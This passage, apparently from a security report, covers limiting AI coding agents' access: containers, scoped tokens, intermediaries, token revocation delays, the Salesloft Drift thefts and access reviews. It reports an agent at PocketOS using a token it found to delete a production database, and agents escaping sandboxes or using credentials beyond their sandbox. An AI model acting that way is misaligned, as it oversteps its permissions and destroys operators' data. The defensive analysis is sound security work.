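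Running the agent in a separate account or container (a closed-off environment with its own files) gives broader protection, because the agent starts without the engineer's home directory, environment variables or browser sessions, and nobody has to find every secret in them first. Someone does have to install the agent's tools there and decide which files to share with it, and those files may contain a token. It is unclear whether a container would have protected PocketOS. Crane says only that the file containing the token was unrelated to the task, while the article in the AI Incident Database says the agent searched the codebase. If the token was in the project folder, it would have been in the container too. The agent may also still have the machine's network access, or be able to start a build job that has its own credentials. Agents have sometimes escaped such environments, so a container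 makes the problem less likely but does not rule it out.

Short-lived, narrow tokens limit the damage when an agent finds one. If the token in PocketOS's file had covered only domain names and expired after an hour, it couldn't have deleted the database, and it would have been harmless by the next day. But the service has to offer such tokens, and they have to be sufficient for the job. 0xsikipon complains that Railway's project tokens can delete a volume but can't rename one, so an automated job that renames volumes needs a broader token. In another forum thread, *Project-token permission for service instance configuration mutations*, a contributor says that some routine changes to a service's settings also need a broader token. When a narrow token can't do ordinary work, people create a broad one, and it often stays on the disk afterwards.

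An intermediary can hold the secret and make the approved calls itself. In the running example, the engineer's company could move the hosting token to a small internal service that accepts only the 4 operations for domain names:

1. The agent asks the intermediary to change a domain record and identifies itself with its own delegated token.
2. The intermediary checks whether this agent, acting for this engineer, may make that change.
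3. It adds the hosting token to the request and sends it to the provider.
4. It returns the result to the agent without the token.

The provider's token still has 40 permissions, but the agent can use only 4 of them. The company can therefore limit access by operation even if the provider doesn't. An intermediary can also check what a request would affect. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, a system that identifies the actual target before deciding whether to allow a request, then checks that the operation reaches that target. In the PocketOS case, such a check could have looked up the volume's identifier, found that it belonged to production and refused the deletion, regardless of what the agent had guessed.

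The main drawback is that someone has to build this service and keep its list of operations up to date, and agents can't do the work it covers while it is down. It also has to run where the agent can't read its files, so it can't run under the engineer's own account on her laptop. If its list includes an operation as general as "send any request to the provider", the agent can again do almost anything the token allows. Like MiniScope and SUDP, the service fails if the agent finds another copy of the token.

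Railway offers its own intermediary, an MCP server. Abdelwahab writes that users log in through a browser and choose which workspaces and projects an agent may reach, and that tokens are short-lived and never stored on disk. Railway's *Scopes and User Consent* explains that an outside application gets access only to the workspaces or projects the user selects, and never more than the user's own role allows. This is much safer than keeping an account token in a file. But Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong. PocketOS's agent sent its request directly to the API, and an agent connected to the MCP server could do the same if it found an old token. The program that connects to the server also has to keep some credential between requests, so whether anything is stored on disk depends on that program.

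### Why tying a token to a device doesn't help

Some services protect tokens by binding them to a device. When the engineer logs in, her laptop creates a key pair and keeps the private key, often in a security chip that never releases it. The authorization server ties the token to the public key. Software on the laptop then uses the private key to sign each request, and the service checks the signature with the public key. A thief who copies the token to another computer can't use it there because he can't produce a valid signature.

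The agent doesn't need to copy anything, because it already runs on the user's laptop under her account. It can usually request a signature the same way her other programs do, or run a command-line tool that requests one. The service receives a valid signature, which shows that the request came from the expected device but not which program made it or why.

Device binding is still useful against leaks. If an agent writes a token into a log or sends it to an outside address, nobody can use it from another machine. Binding also helps when the agent runs in a separate environment without access to the engineer's key, because a bound token in the shared files would not work there. Some keys require a touch or a fingerprint for every signature, which would stop an agent from using them unnoticed. But if the agent makes 20 calls a minute, the engineer would have to touch the key every three seconds.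 If one touch unlocks the key for an hour instead, the agent can use it for the rest of that hour.

### Combining the remedies

The remedies have very different effects on the engineer's agent, which started with 170 permissions:

| Arrangement | Permissions | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 170 | |
| Hosting token removed from the laptop | 120 | Another copy of the token, which brings back 170 |
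| Hosting token replaced by one for domain names only | 124 | A broad token created when the narrow one fails |
| Intermediary holds the hosting token | 124 | Access to the intermediary's files |
| Separate account with a delegated token | 6 | A copy of the hosting token in the shared files, which makes it 56 |
| Separate account and intermediary | 10 | The same copy, which again makes it 56 |

The separate account makes the largest difference because most of the agent's permissions come from the engineer's login, which the other measures leave in place. But the hosting token can do more harm than its 40 permissions suggest, because it can be used to reach the production database. The company should revoke it the same day and issue a replacement only to the intermediary. It can then set up the separate account and search the shared files for anything that looks like a key before the agent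 starts work there. The separate account is worth having even for a repair that doesn't involve domain names, but the intermediary can wait until an agent has to change them.

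## Working out how quickly access must end

With a separate account and an intermediary, the engineer's agent has 10 permissions instead of 170. It needs none of them once the repair is finished, and the company may discover before then that one was a mistake. How quickly the access must end depends on how much the agent could do in the meantime.

### The basic calculation

Excess access can expire, somebody can notice and revoke it, or the next access review can remove it. Only the earliest of these counts. If an agent makes $r$ calls a minute, the number of calls it could make with the excess access is

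$$N = r \times \min(T_{\text{expiry}},\ T_{\text{revoke}},\ T_{\text{review}}),$$

where $T_{\text{revoke}}$ includes the time it takes to notice the problem. At the running example's 20 calls a minute, this gives:

| What ends the access | Time | Possible calls |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry of a five-minute token | 5 minutes | 100 |
| Expiry of a one-hour token | 1 hour | 1,200 |
| Next review in a 90-day cycle | 45 days on average | 1,296,000 |

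The last row assumes that the agent runs day and night and that the excess access arises at a random time between two reviews, so half the cycle remains on average. An agent that works eight hours a day on weekdays would make about 309,000 calls in those 45 days. The comparison is also tilted slightly against short tokens, because the table counts their whole lifetime. If the problem arises at a random moment in a token's lifetime, the averages are 50 and 600 calls.

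The review limits how long the agent can use the hosting token only if the reviewer spots the problem. Otherwise, the agent could use it until somebody happened to notice.

A five-minute token also ends access after five minutes only if the agent can't get another one. Most programs renew their tokens automatically, so an agent with five-minute tokens and a refresh token that lasts 90 days really has access for 90 days. The short lifetime still matters after someone decides to cut the agent off, because the last token it received then stops working within five minutes. In other words, it shortens one part of $T_{\text{revoke}}$. The other parts are often longer, as these invented figures show:

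| Setup | Minutes to notice | Minutes to act | Minutes until the last token expires | Possible calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens | 240 | 10 | 60 | 6,200 |
| Five-minute tokens | 240 | 10 | 5 | 5,100 |
| One-hour tokens, faster alerts | 30 | 10 | 60 | 2,000 |
| Five-minute tokens, faster alerts | 30 | 10 | 5 | 900 |

Switching to five-minute tokens prevents only 18% of the calls if the company takes four hours to notice a problem, but more than half of them if it notices within half an hour. A company with poor alerts should therefore improve those before changing token lifetimes.

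### Choosing a realistic call rate

The figure of 20 calls a minute is made up, and real rates vary a lot. According to TechRadar's *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions that took place over four and a half days in a July 2026 incident. That is an average of 2.7 actions a minute. At that rate, an agent would make 176,000 calls in 45 days instead of 1,296,000. The action count is only a rough guide because it comes second-hand from an opinion article by a security vendor's marketing chief.

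An average over several days also hides bursts. An agent may wait ten minutes for a build and then read 300 files in the next minute. The long-run average is the right rate for a 45-day period, but for a five-minute token the company should use the busiest five minutes in its own logs. It should count sub-agents too, because five working at once, each making 20 calls a minute, can make 500 calls before a five-minute token expires.

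Calls are an imperfect unit in any case, since one call may fetch a single record and another may fetch a whole table. If each call returns $k$ records and the company could tolerate losing at most $L$, access has to end within

$$T = \frac{L}{r \times k}.$$

If the limit is 500 customer records and each call returns one, access must end within 25 minutes, which a team with good alerts could manage. If each call returns 200 records, access must end within seven and a half seconds, and nobody can notice the problem and revoke access that fast.

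The company would then do better to limit the amount of data directly, for instance by allowing 500 records per task however long the task takes. Zhou and Zhang describe two systems that do something similar. ToolFence checks whether an agent's calls stay within an assigned budget, and Bounded Agents tracks a session's history and budget and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. The Bounded Agents guarantee assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time. Otherwise, two sub-agents could request the last 100 records at once and both receive them.

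### Damage that accumulates and damage done in one call

When an agent copies records one by one, ending its access even a minute sooner reduces the loss. But when it deletes data, the first call does all the damage. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production database in nine seconds. Quarterly reviews are far too slow to prevent that, and a five-minute token would also have allowed the deletion if it was valid when the agent used it.

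Expiry does help with forgotten credentials, and it makes some accidents less likely. If one call in 10,000 is a disastrous mistake that only the excess access makes possible, the chance of at least one such mistake in $N$ calls is

$$1 - 0.9999^N.$$

This is 1% for 100 calls, 11% for 1,200 and almost 100% for 1,296,000. But the formula assumes that mistakes happen at random and are spread evenly over time. An agent that picks up a token to delete something will use it straight away, so the token's remaining lifetime makes no difference.

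To protect against a single damaging call, the company needs a narrower scope that excludes the call, a check before it goes through, or a way to reverse its effect. For example, Railway allows 48 hours to undo a deletion, which gives people enough time to respond even when the deletion takes only nine seconds.

Among the 6 permissions for the staging repair, reading logs and starting builds do damage gradually, through copied data and wasted computing time, so ending access quickly helps. Changing the configuration can do damage in one call, but the company can restore the old version if it kept one. Restarting staging interrupts a test service for a minute or so. Reading the configuration can expose a password in one call, even though it looks like the safest permission. The company can change the password afterwards, but should probably keep it out of the configuration in the first place.

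### Why revoked access keeps working

An agent often continues for a while after an administrator revokes its access, for reasons that have little to do with the agent.

Many services use self-contained tokens, such as the sample token for the deployment service, and check the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but the service doesn't learn if someone has revoked the token. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post on research by the security firm ERNW, gives a limit of 90 minutes for Entra ID, Microsoft's login system for organisations. An access token already issued can keep working for up to that long after an administrator disables the account and revokes its refresh tokens. The post also mentions earlier tests by Fabian Bader in which ordinary tokens sometimes stopped working sooner after someone disabled or deleted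 the account.

OAuth has a standard way for a service to check with the issuer whether a token is still valid, called introspection. It also has a standard way to tell the issuer to revoke a token, but that message doesn't reach the services that accept the token, so revocation takes effect only at services that check with the issuer. Entra ID supports neither. Insinuator reports that Microsoft left out introspection because an extra request to the issuer for every call would add too much overhead. An older proposal would have let services download a list of revoked tokens, but it expired without becoming a standard.

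Microsoft's objection matters less for a small company. Fifty agents making 20 calls a minute each would need about 17 checks a second, which an ordinary server can probably handle. If the deployment service stored each result for 30 seconds, it would make far fewer checks, and a revoked agent could make at most 10 more calls. However, every call would depend on the login system being up.

Refresh tokens cause another kind of delay. If someone revokes the agent's access token but not its refresh token, the agent can use the refresh token to get a new access token and keep working, probably without anyone noticing the interruption.

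Services also store copies of people's permissions and don't always update them at once. Microsoft warns that changes to group membership or access policies can take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange Online, its email service, though it has cut this delay to two hours for some policy updates. So if an administrator removes the engineer from a group to restrict her agent, the agent could still have time to make 28,800 more calls. For urgent cases, Microsoft advises revoking the user's sessions as well.

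Some actions have left the agent's hands by the time anyone revokes its access. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent:

1. The agent gets approval for an order while version 41 of its authority is in force, and the order goes into a queue.
2. Market conditions change, and the system lowers the agent's trading limit. This makes version 42 the current one.
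3. A program takes the order from the queue. If it treats the earlier approval as final, it submits an order that the agent may no longer be allowed to make.
4. If it compares version numbers instead, it rejects the order, which then needs a new approval under version 42.

Shajari built this check and tested it with a simulated broker, which is evidence that it works in that setting but not that it suits others. Still, the idea is simple enough to try elsewhere. If the engineer's agent schedules a restart for the evening and loses its permission in the afternoon, the scheduler should check the permission again before restarting anything. Zhou and Zhang point out that a retry can also repeat an action whose outcome is unknown, and that a copy of the data can remain after the agent loses access to the source.

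A running sub-agent may have tokens of its own, and revoking the parent's token doesn't necessarily affect those. For the engineer's agent, a sensible order of work would be:

1. Stop the agent and every sub-agent it started, if the company controls the machines they run on.
2. Tell the authorization server to refuse both new exchanges and renewals for all of them.
3. Revoke the existing access tokens at every service that supports this.
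4. Cancel the agent's queued jobs and scheduled retries.
5. Wait until the longest-lived token must have expired, then check the logs for any calls made in the meantime.

If step 3 comes first, an agent that can still renew its tokens will replace them.

### Telling services when something changes

The issuer can notify services when something has gone wrong, so they don't have to check every token with it. Microsoft's version, continuous access evaluation, has been generally available in Entra ID since January 2022. It follows a profile of the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID standard for exchanging security events between organisations' systems.

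Microsoft says that when an administrator revokes a user's sessions, Entra ID sends the event to the service, which checks the next request against the events it has received. The service rejects the unexpired token and tells the program to get a new one. When the program requests it, Entra ID checks all the conditions again and makes the user log in. The same happens if someone disables or deletes the account or changes the password. Services can also report back to Entra ID, for instance when a request comes from an unexpected network.

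Microsoft promises near-immediate effect but allows for delays of up to 15 minutes. Insinuator measured the delays by sending a request every 10 seconds until the service refused it. Converted into calls by the running example's agent, they look like this:

| Situation | Delay | Possible calls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token | Up to 90 minutes | Up to 1,800 |
| Continuous evaluation, Microsoft's stated maximum | 15 minutes | 300 |
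| Exchange Online, measured | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 100 |
| SharePoint Online and Teams, most events, measured | 10 to 40 seconds | 3 to 13 |
| Request from a forbidden network, measured | None | 0 |

The researchers took only three measurements for each combination of service and event, and they describe the results as a rough guide. Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach most Microsoft 365 data, took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. Even the slowest of these times was much shorter than 90 minutes.

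However, only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services and other resources for which the researchers obtained readable tokens supported continuous evaluation. Azure DevOps, where companies store and build code, was one of them. Microsoft says that without this feature, Azure DevOps may take up to an hour to detect that someone has deleted an account. Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys, and the service that manages Azure's cloud resources showed no sign of support, although these are where a coding agent could do the most harm.

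The program also has to request the protection each time it asks for a token, and Microsoft's own programs often don't. *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) argues that Microsoft's programs should by now use protected tokens whenever they can. A company therefore has to check which kind of token its agent receives, which it can do for each login in Entra ID's sign-in logs.

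Removing someone from a role or group isn't one of the events that trigger an immediate refusal. This makes least privilege harder to enforce, because removing a permission an agent shouldn't have is a much more common correction than disabling its account.

An agent with its own identity gets even less coverage. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* says that for programs' accounts, the feature covers only requests to Microsoft Graph. It doesn't support managed identities, which are accounts whose credentials Microsoft's cloud handles automatically so that nobody has to store a key. A company that follows good advice, giving its agent a separate account and keeping keys off the disk, may therefore wait longer for a revocation to take effect than if the agent had borrowed the engineer's login. The separate account is still better because her login has 120 permissions,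 but the company should keep the agent's token lifetimes short, since it can't rely on revocation events.

Microsoft has instead lengthened the lifetime of protected tokens, which can now last up to 28 hours. In the tests, 7 of the 33 supported resources issued tokens this long. Microsoft says the longer lifetime makes applications more stable without weakening security, because events end access when necessary. That isn't true for problems missing from the event list. An agent with an excess permission could make 33,600 calls in 28 hours, and no event would stop it. Administrators can bring the lifetime back to 60 to 90 minutes by setting how often users must sign in, and the researchers found that any value for this setting works.

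Microsoft's system has no public interface that would let other companies add their services. The engineer's deployment service would have to use introspection or short-lived tokens instead.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

An attack in August 2025 showed how much can happen between the first misuse of a token and its revocation. Drift, a chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, answers visitors on companies' websites. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of their own customers, and Drift held an OAuth token for each connection. Human attackers stole these tokens and used them to copy data. The chat agent took no part in the attack, so the case isn't evidence of how agents behave, but agents use the same kind of token.

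According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and later entered Drift's cloud environment, where they took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's account of the thefts. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline of its own case.

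| Date in August 2025 | What happened | Days since first known use |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Attackers begin using stolen tokens at Drift customers' Salesforce accounts | 0 |
| 9 | They use tokens for another product, Drift Email, to read mail in a few Google accounts | 1 |
| 12 | They log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account | 4 |
| 13 | They take the first customer data from Cloudflare | 5 |
| 17 | They export the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds | 9 |
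| 18 | Last known theft in the campaign | 10 |
| 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens | 12 |
| 23 | Salesloft and Salesforce inform Cloudflare | 15 |
| 28 | Google confirms the theft of the Drift Email tokens, which it then revokes | 20 |

Austin Larsen of Google told CyberScoop that the company knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations" (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). He later spoke of at least 700 victims, according to The Record. Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers", which may be true as a share of its business but doesn't convey the scale of the attack.

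An agent making 20 calls a minute, as in the running example, could have made 345,600 calls in the 12 days from first use to revocation. The attackers needed far fewer. Cloudflare's timeline lists about 20 logins and requests over five days, most of them preparation, and the agent could make that many in one minute. The attackers could have completed the export itself before a five-minute token expired.

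To protect Cloudflare completely, Salesloft would have had to revoke the tokens within about five days of their first use. Revoking them within nine days would still have prevented the large export. Both deadlines are long by the standards of the previous tables, so better detection could have made a real difference here, even with the same token lifetimes. Shorter-lived access tokens alone might have achieved little, because Drift needed to renew its access for months, and attackers who had obtained its refresh tokens could have renewed theirs too.

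Restricting the network addresses from which the token could be used might have worked better than either. Salesloft says that all genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of addresses, while the attackers connected from rented servers and through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. A Salesforce account that accepted Drift's token only from Drift's addresses would have blocked those connections without anyone having to detect the attack. The attackers had been inside Drift's cloud environment and might have found a way to connect from there, but that would have been harder.

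The revocation also covered only the tokens that Salesloft knew were affected and could control. It missed the Drift Email tokens, which Google revoked more than a week later. Customers who had connected Drift to other services through API keys had to revoke those keys themselves.

The attackers had meanwhile been searching the stolen data for more credentials. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the support cases, where customers had presumably pasted them while asking for help. It replaced them between 26 and 29 August, so the attackers had had them for at least nine days. Revoking Drift's access on 20 August did not disable these tokens. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used them, but exposure has to be calculated again for every credential that attackers can obtain with the first one.

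### What short lifetimes cost

Short-lived tokens have drawbacks, which is why not every company uses them. Microsoft says it tried reducing token lifetimes and found that this made its services less pleasant and less reliable "without eliminating risks". These drawbacks are real, even though Microsoft has an interest in presenting continuous evaluation as the better answer.

Short token lifetimes disrupt long tasks most. An agent that spends three hours copying a database needs 2 renewals with one-hour tokens and 35 with five-minute tokens. If one renewal in a thousand fails and the agent gives up when that happens, the task fails 0.2% of the time with one-hour tokens and 3.4% with five-minute tokens. Retrying failed renewals prevents most of these failures, but it doesn't help when the user has to approve the renewal and isn't available.

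Events can interrupt long tasks as well. SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation*, the manual for a product that manages companies' accounts, warns that long-running operations fail if someone disables the program's account partway through. Revocation is meant to stop the program, but it can leave a job half done. An agent that loses access to both databases after moving 6,000 of 10,000 records can't finish the move or reverse it. Tasks like this should run in small steps, each of which leaves the data in a usable state. Somebody also needs separate access to clean up afterwards.

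Short tokens also make agents depend more on the authorization server. If it is down for 20 minutes, a third of agents with one-hour tokens lose access before it returns, assuming the tokens expire at evenly spread times. With five-minute tokens, all of the agents lose access, and most are idle for at least 15 minutes. The server also handles more requests, since a thousand agents that each use four services request 48,000 tokens an hour instead of 4,000.

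The engineer's company can avoid much of this by setting two limits. It can let the agent renew its access only for as long as the repair should take, perhaps four hours, and make each token last five or ten minutes. If everyone forgets about the agent, it loses access after those four hours. If the company revokes its access sooner, the agent can't renew, and its current token expires within minutes. For an overnight job, the company can extend the renewal period without making the tokens last longer.

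The hosting token never expires, but it needs no such arrangement once the intermediary holds it. If the company removes the agent from the intermediary's list, the agent's next call fails.

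## Redesigning the periodic access review

When the engineer's agent can renew its access for only four hours, nobody has to remove that access at the end of the quarter. The company still has to review whatever doesn't expire, such as the engineer's own role, the ceiling of 30 permissions for coding agents, and the hosting token that the intermediary holds. But its existing review procedure assumes that account holders are employees who stay for years.

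### An ordinary review

A typical review goes like this:

1. The team in charge of accounts exports every account and its permissions from each application, and uses personnel records to match accounts to employees.
2. The team divides the list among reviewers, mostly managers and the people responsible for each application. In DataBee's *Reviewing Access (The Review Queue)*, a manual for one review product, a line shows an employee, an application and a role, with some context.
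3. Reviewers mark each line to keep or remove. In a tutorial from Oracle, an employee reviews her own access before her line manager does.
4. Administrators remove the rejected permissions and check that they are gone.
5. The team stores the decisions for auditors.

The Missouri Office of Administration tells state agencies to look for inactive and ownerless accounts in periodic access reviews. It also tells them to check whether users have completed any required training, which has no obvious equivalent for an AI agent.

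Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues note in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (2024) that a large review can take so long that the next one begins before it ends. By the time a manager reviews an entry, the exported access data may be weeks old.

### What the rules require and what is custom

PCI DSS 4.0.1, the payment card industry's security standard, binds companies through contracts rather than by statute. Requirement 7.2.4 calls for a review of people's accounts, including those of outside vendors, at least every six months, and management must acknowledge that the access remains appropriate. According to myctrl.tools, the requirement was only a recommended practice until 31 March 2025.

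Requirement 7.2.5.1 covers service accounts and sets no fixed review interval. The audit firm Schellman explains that the company chooses the interval through its own risk analysis. According to WithPCI, these reviews are meant to find rights that remain after a system's function has changed.

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, lets each organisation decide how often to review access. The current text of its control AC-2, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, also requires organisations to notify account managers when someone leaves, transfers or no longer needs the same access. An older version, in Open Security Architecture's *AC-02 Account Management*, required at least one review a year.

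Baumer and colleagues list the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on companies' financial reporting, among the regulations that prompt access reviews. They write that organisations usually need only one review a year, but that some hold one every quarter, hoping not to fail for lack of participation.

| Source | People's accounts | Service accounts |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | At least every six months | Interval from the company's risk analysis |
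| NIST AC-2 | Interval the organisation chooses | Interval the organisation chooses |
| Common practice under laws such as Sarbanes-Oxley | Yearly, or quarterly by choice | No separate custom that Baumer and colleagues report |

The 90-day cycle in the running example is therefore a custom. A company can change it without breaking any of these rules, as long as it still reviews people's accounts often enough.

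None of the requirements quoted here mentions agents. An agent with its own account most naturally counts as a service account, so a company under PCI DSS could review it much more often, or less often if its risk analysis supported that. An agent that uses the engineer's login has no account of its own to review, and the company can meet the six-month requirement for her account without anyone considering the agent.

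### How well reviewers decide

Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, interviewed practitioners about access reviews, who described huge lists, technical complexity, frequent reviews, human errors and exceptional cases. They designed an interface called AuthzMap on the idea that a reviewer needs to understand a person's job and the history of their access, and compared it with two commercial products in a study with 340 participants. AuthzMap made reviewing more efficient in 5 of 7 tasks, but it improved accuracy in only one task and reduced it in another. (The abstract of Jaferian's thesis, *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*, gives 430 participants and the same efficiency results.) Better software seems to speed up reviews more than it improves their accuracy.

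Evidence from a real review comes from Groll, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling*. They obtained the results of one quarterly round at a large European company, in which 855 reviewers checked the access of 10,891 employees. Groll (2025), who reprints the study in his dissertation, gives these figures:

| Decision | Lines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 67,116 | 93.9% |
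| Remove | 887 | 1.2% |
| None | 3,461 | 4.8% |

Reviewers may have removed only 1.2% of the access because most of it was correct, so the low rate doesn't prove that they were careless. Ten experts whom Baumer and colleagues interviewed estimated that 22.8% of permissions in medium and large organisations are excessive. At that rate, reviewers should have removed about 16,300 of these lines, but they removed 887. However, the estimate is an informed guess about organisations in general, and this company may already have removed much of its excess access in earlier reviews.

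Groll and his colleagues also looked for individual mistakes. They trained a simple model on each reviewer's decisions to predict what that reviewer would decide about someone else's access. For every permission that a reviewer had kept, the other reviewers' models voted on whether to keep it, and a model's vote counted for more if its reviewer had decided on similar cases. In the data for one large application, this method flagged 33 of 34,744 approvals, and the company's experts confirmed 30 of them as errors. The researchers had set a strict threshold to get a short list, so these numbers are a poor guide to the total number of errors.

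Some of the errors had ordinary causes. After two employees left the company, their manager marked their permissions for removal, but a system administrator who hadn't heard they were gone kept four of their other permissions. Other errors apparently occurred because reviewers pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly.

In an experiment, Baumer and colleagues gave 102 students, mostly from business informatics and IT security, a one-page description of a fictional marketing department and asked them to review 160 permissions, half of which the researchers knew were excessive. The students took 22 minutes on average, about 8 seconds per permission. After the review, 21.6% of the remaining permissions were excessive, down from 50%. The published averages imply that a typical student removed about 61 of the 80 excessive permissions and 9 of the 80 needed ones.

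That is a decent result, but the conditions were favourable. The page contained everything the students needed, and no colleague would complain about losing access. In a company, wrongly removing a permission soon causes a complaint, and everyone knows who removed it, while a permission wrongly kept may go unnoticed for years, and all the earlier reviewers who kept it share the blame. Even without those pressures, the students kept 56.1% of the permissions when 50% would have been correct.

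Spending longer on the review did not make students more accurate overall, but the six who finished within six minutes did much worse than average. Students' ratings of their own performance matched their results fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61. A company can't measure accuracy directly because it has no answer sheet, but it can ask reviewers how well they think they did and have a colleague recheck any list whose reviewer was unsure.

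### Three ways agents defeat the method

A review of people can rely on one export per quarter because most employees are there on the day. If an agent exists for $d$ days and the company exports its accounts once every 90 days, the chance that the agent is on the list is

$$p = \frac{d}{90} \quad \text{for } d \le 90.$$

A quarterly review that lists the agents running at one moment has a 1 in 90 chance of including an agent that exists for one day, and a 1 in 540 chance of including the four-hour repair agent. If the company starts 900 one-day agents in a quarter, spread evenly, about 10 will be on the list and the other 890 will start and end between reviews. Monthly reviews would still miss 29 out of 30 one-day agents, and each list would include more agents only if more were running at once.

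If a finished agent's access ended when it did, a review that misses it does no further harm, but the next agent will get the same permissions. Suppose the rule that creates these agents gives each one an unnecessary permission to delete builds. A careful reviewer may remove the permission from all 10 agents in the review, but the rule will still give it to the agent that starts tomorrow.

Inherited access causes a different problem because it appears under the user's name. The engineer's manager correctly lets her keep her role because he knows her job includes restarting services. Reviewing more carefully wouldn't help him, since the review entry doesn't show that an agent uses the same role or how much of the role's access the agent needs.

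A list also shows permissions one at a time, while an agent can combine them. Groll describes a purchasing process in which one employee orders goods, confirms their delivery and pays for them. Anyone with all three permissions can make the company pay for goods that never arrived. Three application owners might each review one of these permissions and reasonably keep it.

Companies already limit dangerous combinations of permissions for employees through separation of duty, rules about which tasks the same person must not perform. A program can apply those rules to agents too, and it should check all of one person's agents together, since they can pass work to each other. But somebody has to write each rule in advance. An agent with 12 permissions has 66 possible pairs, and most dangerous combinations won't be as familiar as ordering goods and paying for them.

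### The workload, line by line and by template

Suppose a company has 400 employees, each with 5 agents, and each agent has 12 grants (permissions that somebody or some rule has given it). A line-by-line review has

$$400 \times 5 \times 12 = 24{,}000$$

lines, and at 30 seconds a line it takes 200 hours. If 40 managers share the work, each gets 600 lines and spends 5 hours on them. In the review that Groll and his colleagues studied, the average was 84 lines per reviewer. The students' pace of 8 seconds would reduce the total to about 55 hours, but they had a page of clear instructions, and a manager judging an unfamiliar agent probably needs longer.

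Holding access reviews more often would take a lot of staff time. A weekly review would take 200 hours a week, full-time work for five people, and would still miss most agents that exist for one day.

Most of those 2,000 agents are probably copies of a few designs. If the company creates them from 40 templates, each of which fixes the 12 grants for one kind of agent, a reviewer can check the templates instead:

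| What people review | Lines | Time per line | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent | 24,000 | 30 seconds | 200 |
| Every template | 480 | 30 seconds | 4 |
| Every template, more carefully | 480 | 5 minutes | 40 |

Spending five minutes on each line seems a better use of the time saved than finishing in 4 hours. A bad decision on one template affects 50 agents on average. The students overlooked about 24% of the excessive permissions, and a company shouldn't assume that its reviewers do much better. Two people could each review every template independently in a combined 80 hours, less than half of the original 200.

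The saving depends on agents' permissions matching their templates. If 5% of the agents have extra permissions, someone has to review those 100 agents individually, which adds 1,200 lines and 10 hours. To find them, a program also has to compare each agent's actual permissions with its template every day. NHIMG's *User access reviews are failing the scale test in IAM governance* similarly says that reviewing groups of employees instead of individual grants works only if the groups reflect reality.

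Preventing departures from the template is better than finding them later. The company can make the authorization server refuse any request outside the template, and stop users from adding connectors to an agent themselves. It also has to keep other credentials out of the agent's reach, because the template doesn't limit those.

A template sets only the most an agent can be permitted to do. When a user delegates access to an agent, the agent's permissions also depend on the user's, so the company has to keep reviewing its employees' access too.

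### A different set of reviews

A better design removes most access automatically and involves people only when something has changed or when they can correct a rule that affects many agents.

Every grant should have an end date and expire by default unless a person extends it. In an ordinary review, access often continues if nobody answers, which would have preserved the 3,461 undecided lines in Groll's data. But some of those lines were undecided because reviewers were ill or had technical problems, so a company that lets everything lapse will also cut off access that people need for their work. It should warn the owner beforehand, name a deputy who can decide, and make it easy to restore a grant the same day.

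Baumer and colleagues tested something close to expiry. For one group of students, the software preselected "reject" on every line, and the students could change it. This group removed 77 permissions on average, compared with 68 in a group without preselected answers. It wasn't significantly more accurate, though, because it also removed more of the needed permissions. Expiry will therefore probably reduce excess access but lead to more complaints.

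**Removal of unused permissions.** NIST's control AC-2(3), in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, calls for organisations to disable accounts that have expired, have no owner or have been inactive for a set time. A company can do the same for individual permissions. It should count use per template, because a one-day agent has too little history to examine. If agents from the coding template used 18 of its 30 permissions last quarter, the company can remove the other 12, except for any that someone has marked as necessary in an emergency.

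An agent's use of a permission is weaker evidence that it needs the permission than a person's use would be. In the simulations described earlier, agents often picked a powerful tool when a weaker one was enough, and a log would record that as use. Someone should therefore check whether the tasks could have succeeded without the most harmful of the 18 permissions.

**Reviews after a change.** AC-2 already requires notice when an employee transfers or leaves. For agents, the company needs a few more triggers:

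| What changed | What to check | Until someone has checked |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Whether the agent still has a purpose and the new owner accepts it | The agent runs for a few more days, then stops |
| Tool | Which permissions and credentials the tool adds, and what they allow in combination with the old ones | The tool stays off |
| Model | Whether the new model keeps to the limits on the same tasks | The old model stays in use |
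| Task | Which permissions the new task needs and which it no longer needs | The agent gets no new permissions |

A change of model is the easiest change to overlook because the list of permissions stays the same, even though the new model may use them differently. The Anthropic models compared earlier differed widely in how often they used credentials or files outside their sandbox. A review that only compares permission lists would miss such a change in risk.

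These reviews are small. If each of the 40 templates changes twice a quarter and a reviewer rereads all 12 lines each time at 5 minutes a line, they take 80 hours a quarter. Reading only the changed lines would take less time but could miss combinations of old and new permissions. The triggers also depend on somebody recording the change. An HR system will show that an owner has left, but not that a team has started using its log reader to answer customers' questions.

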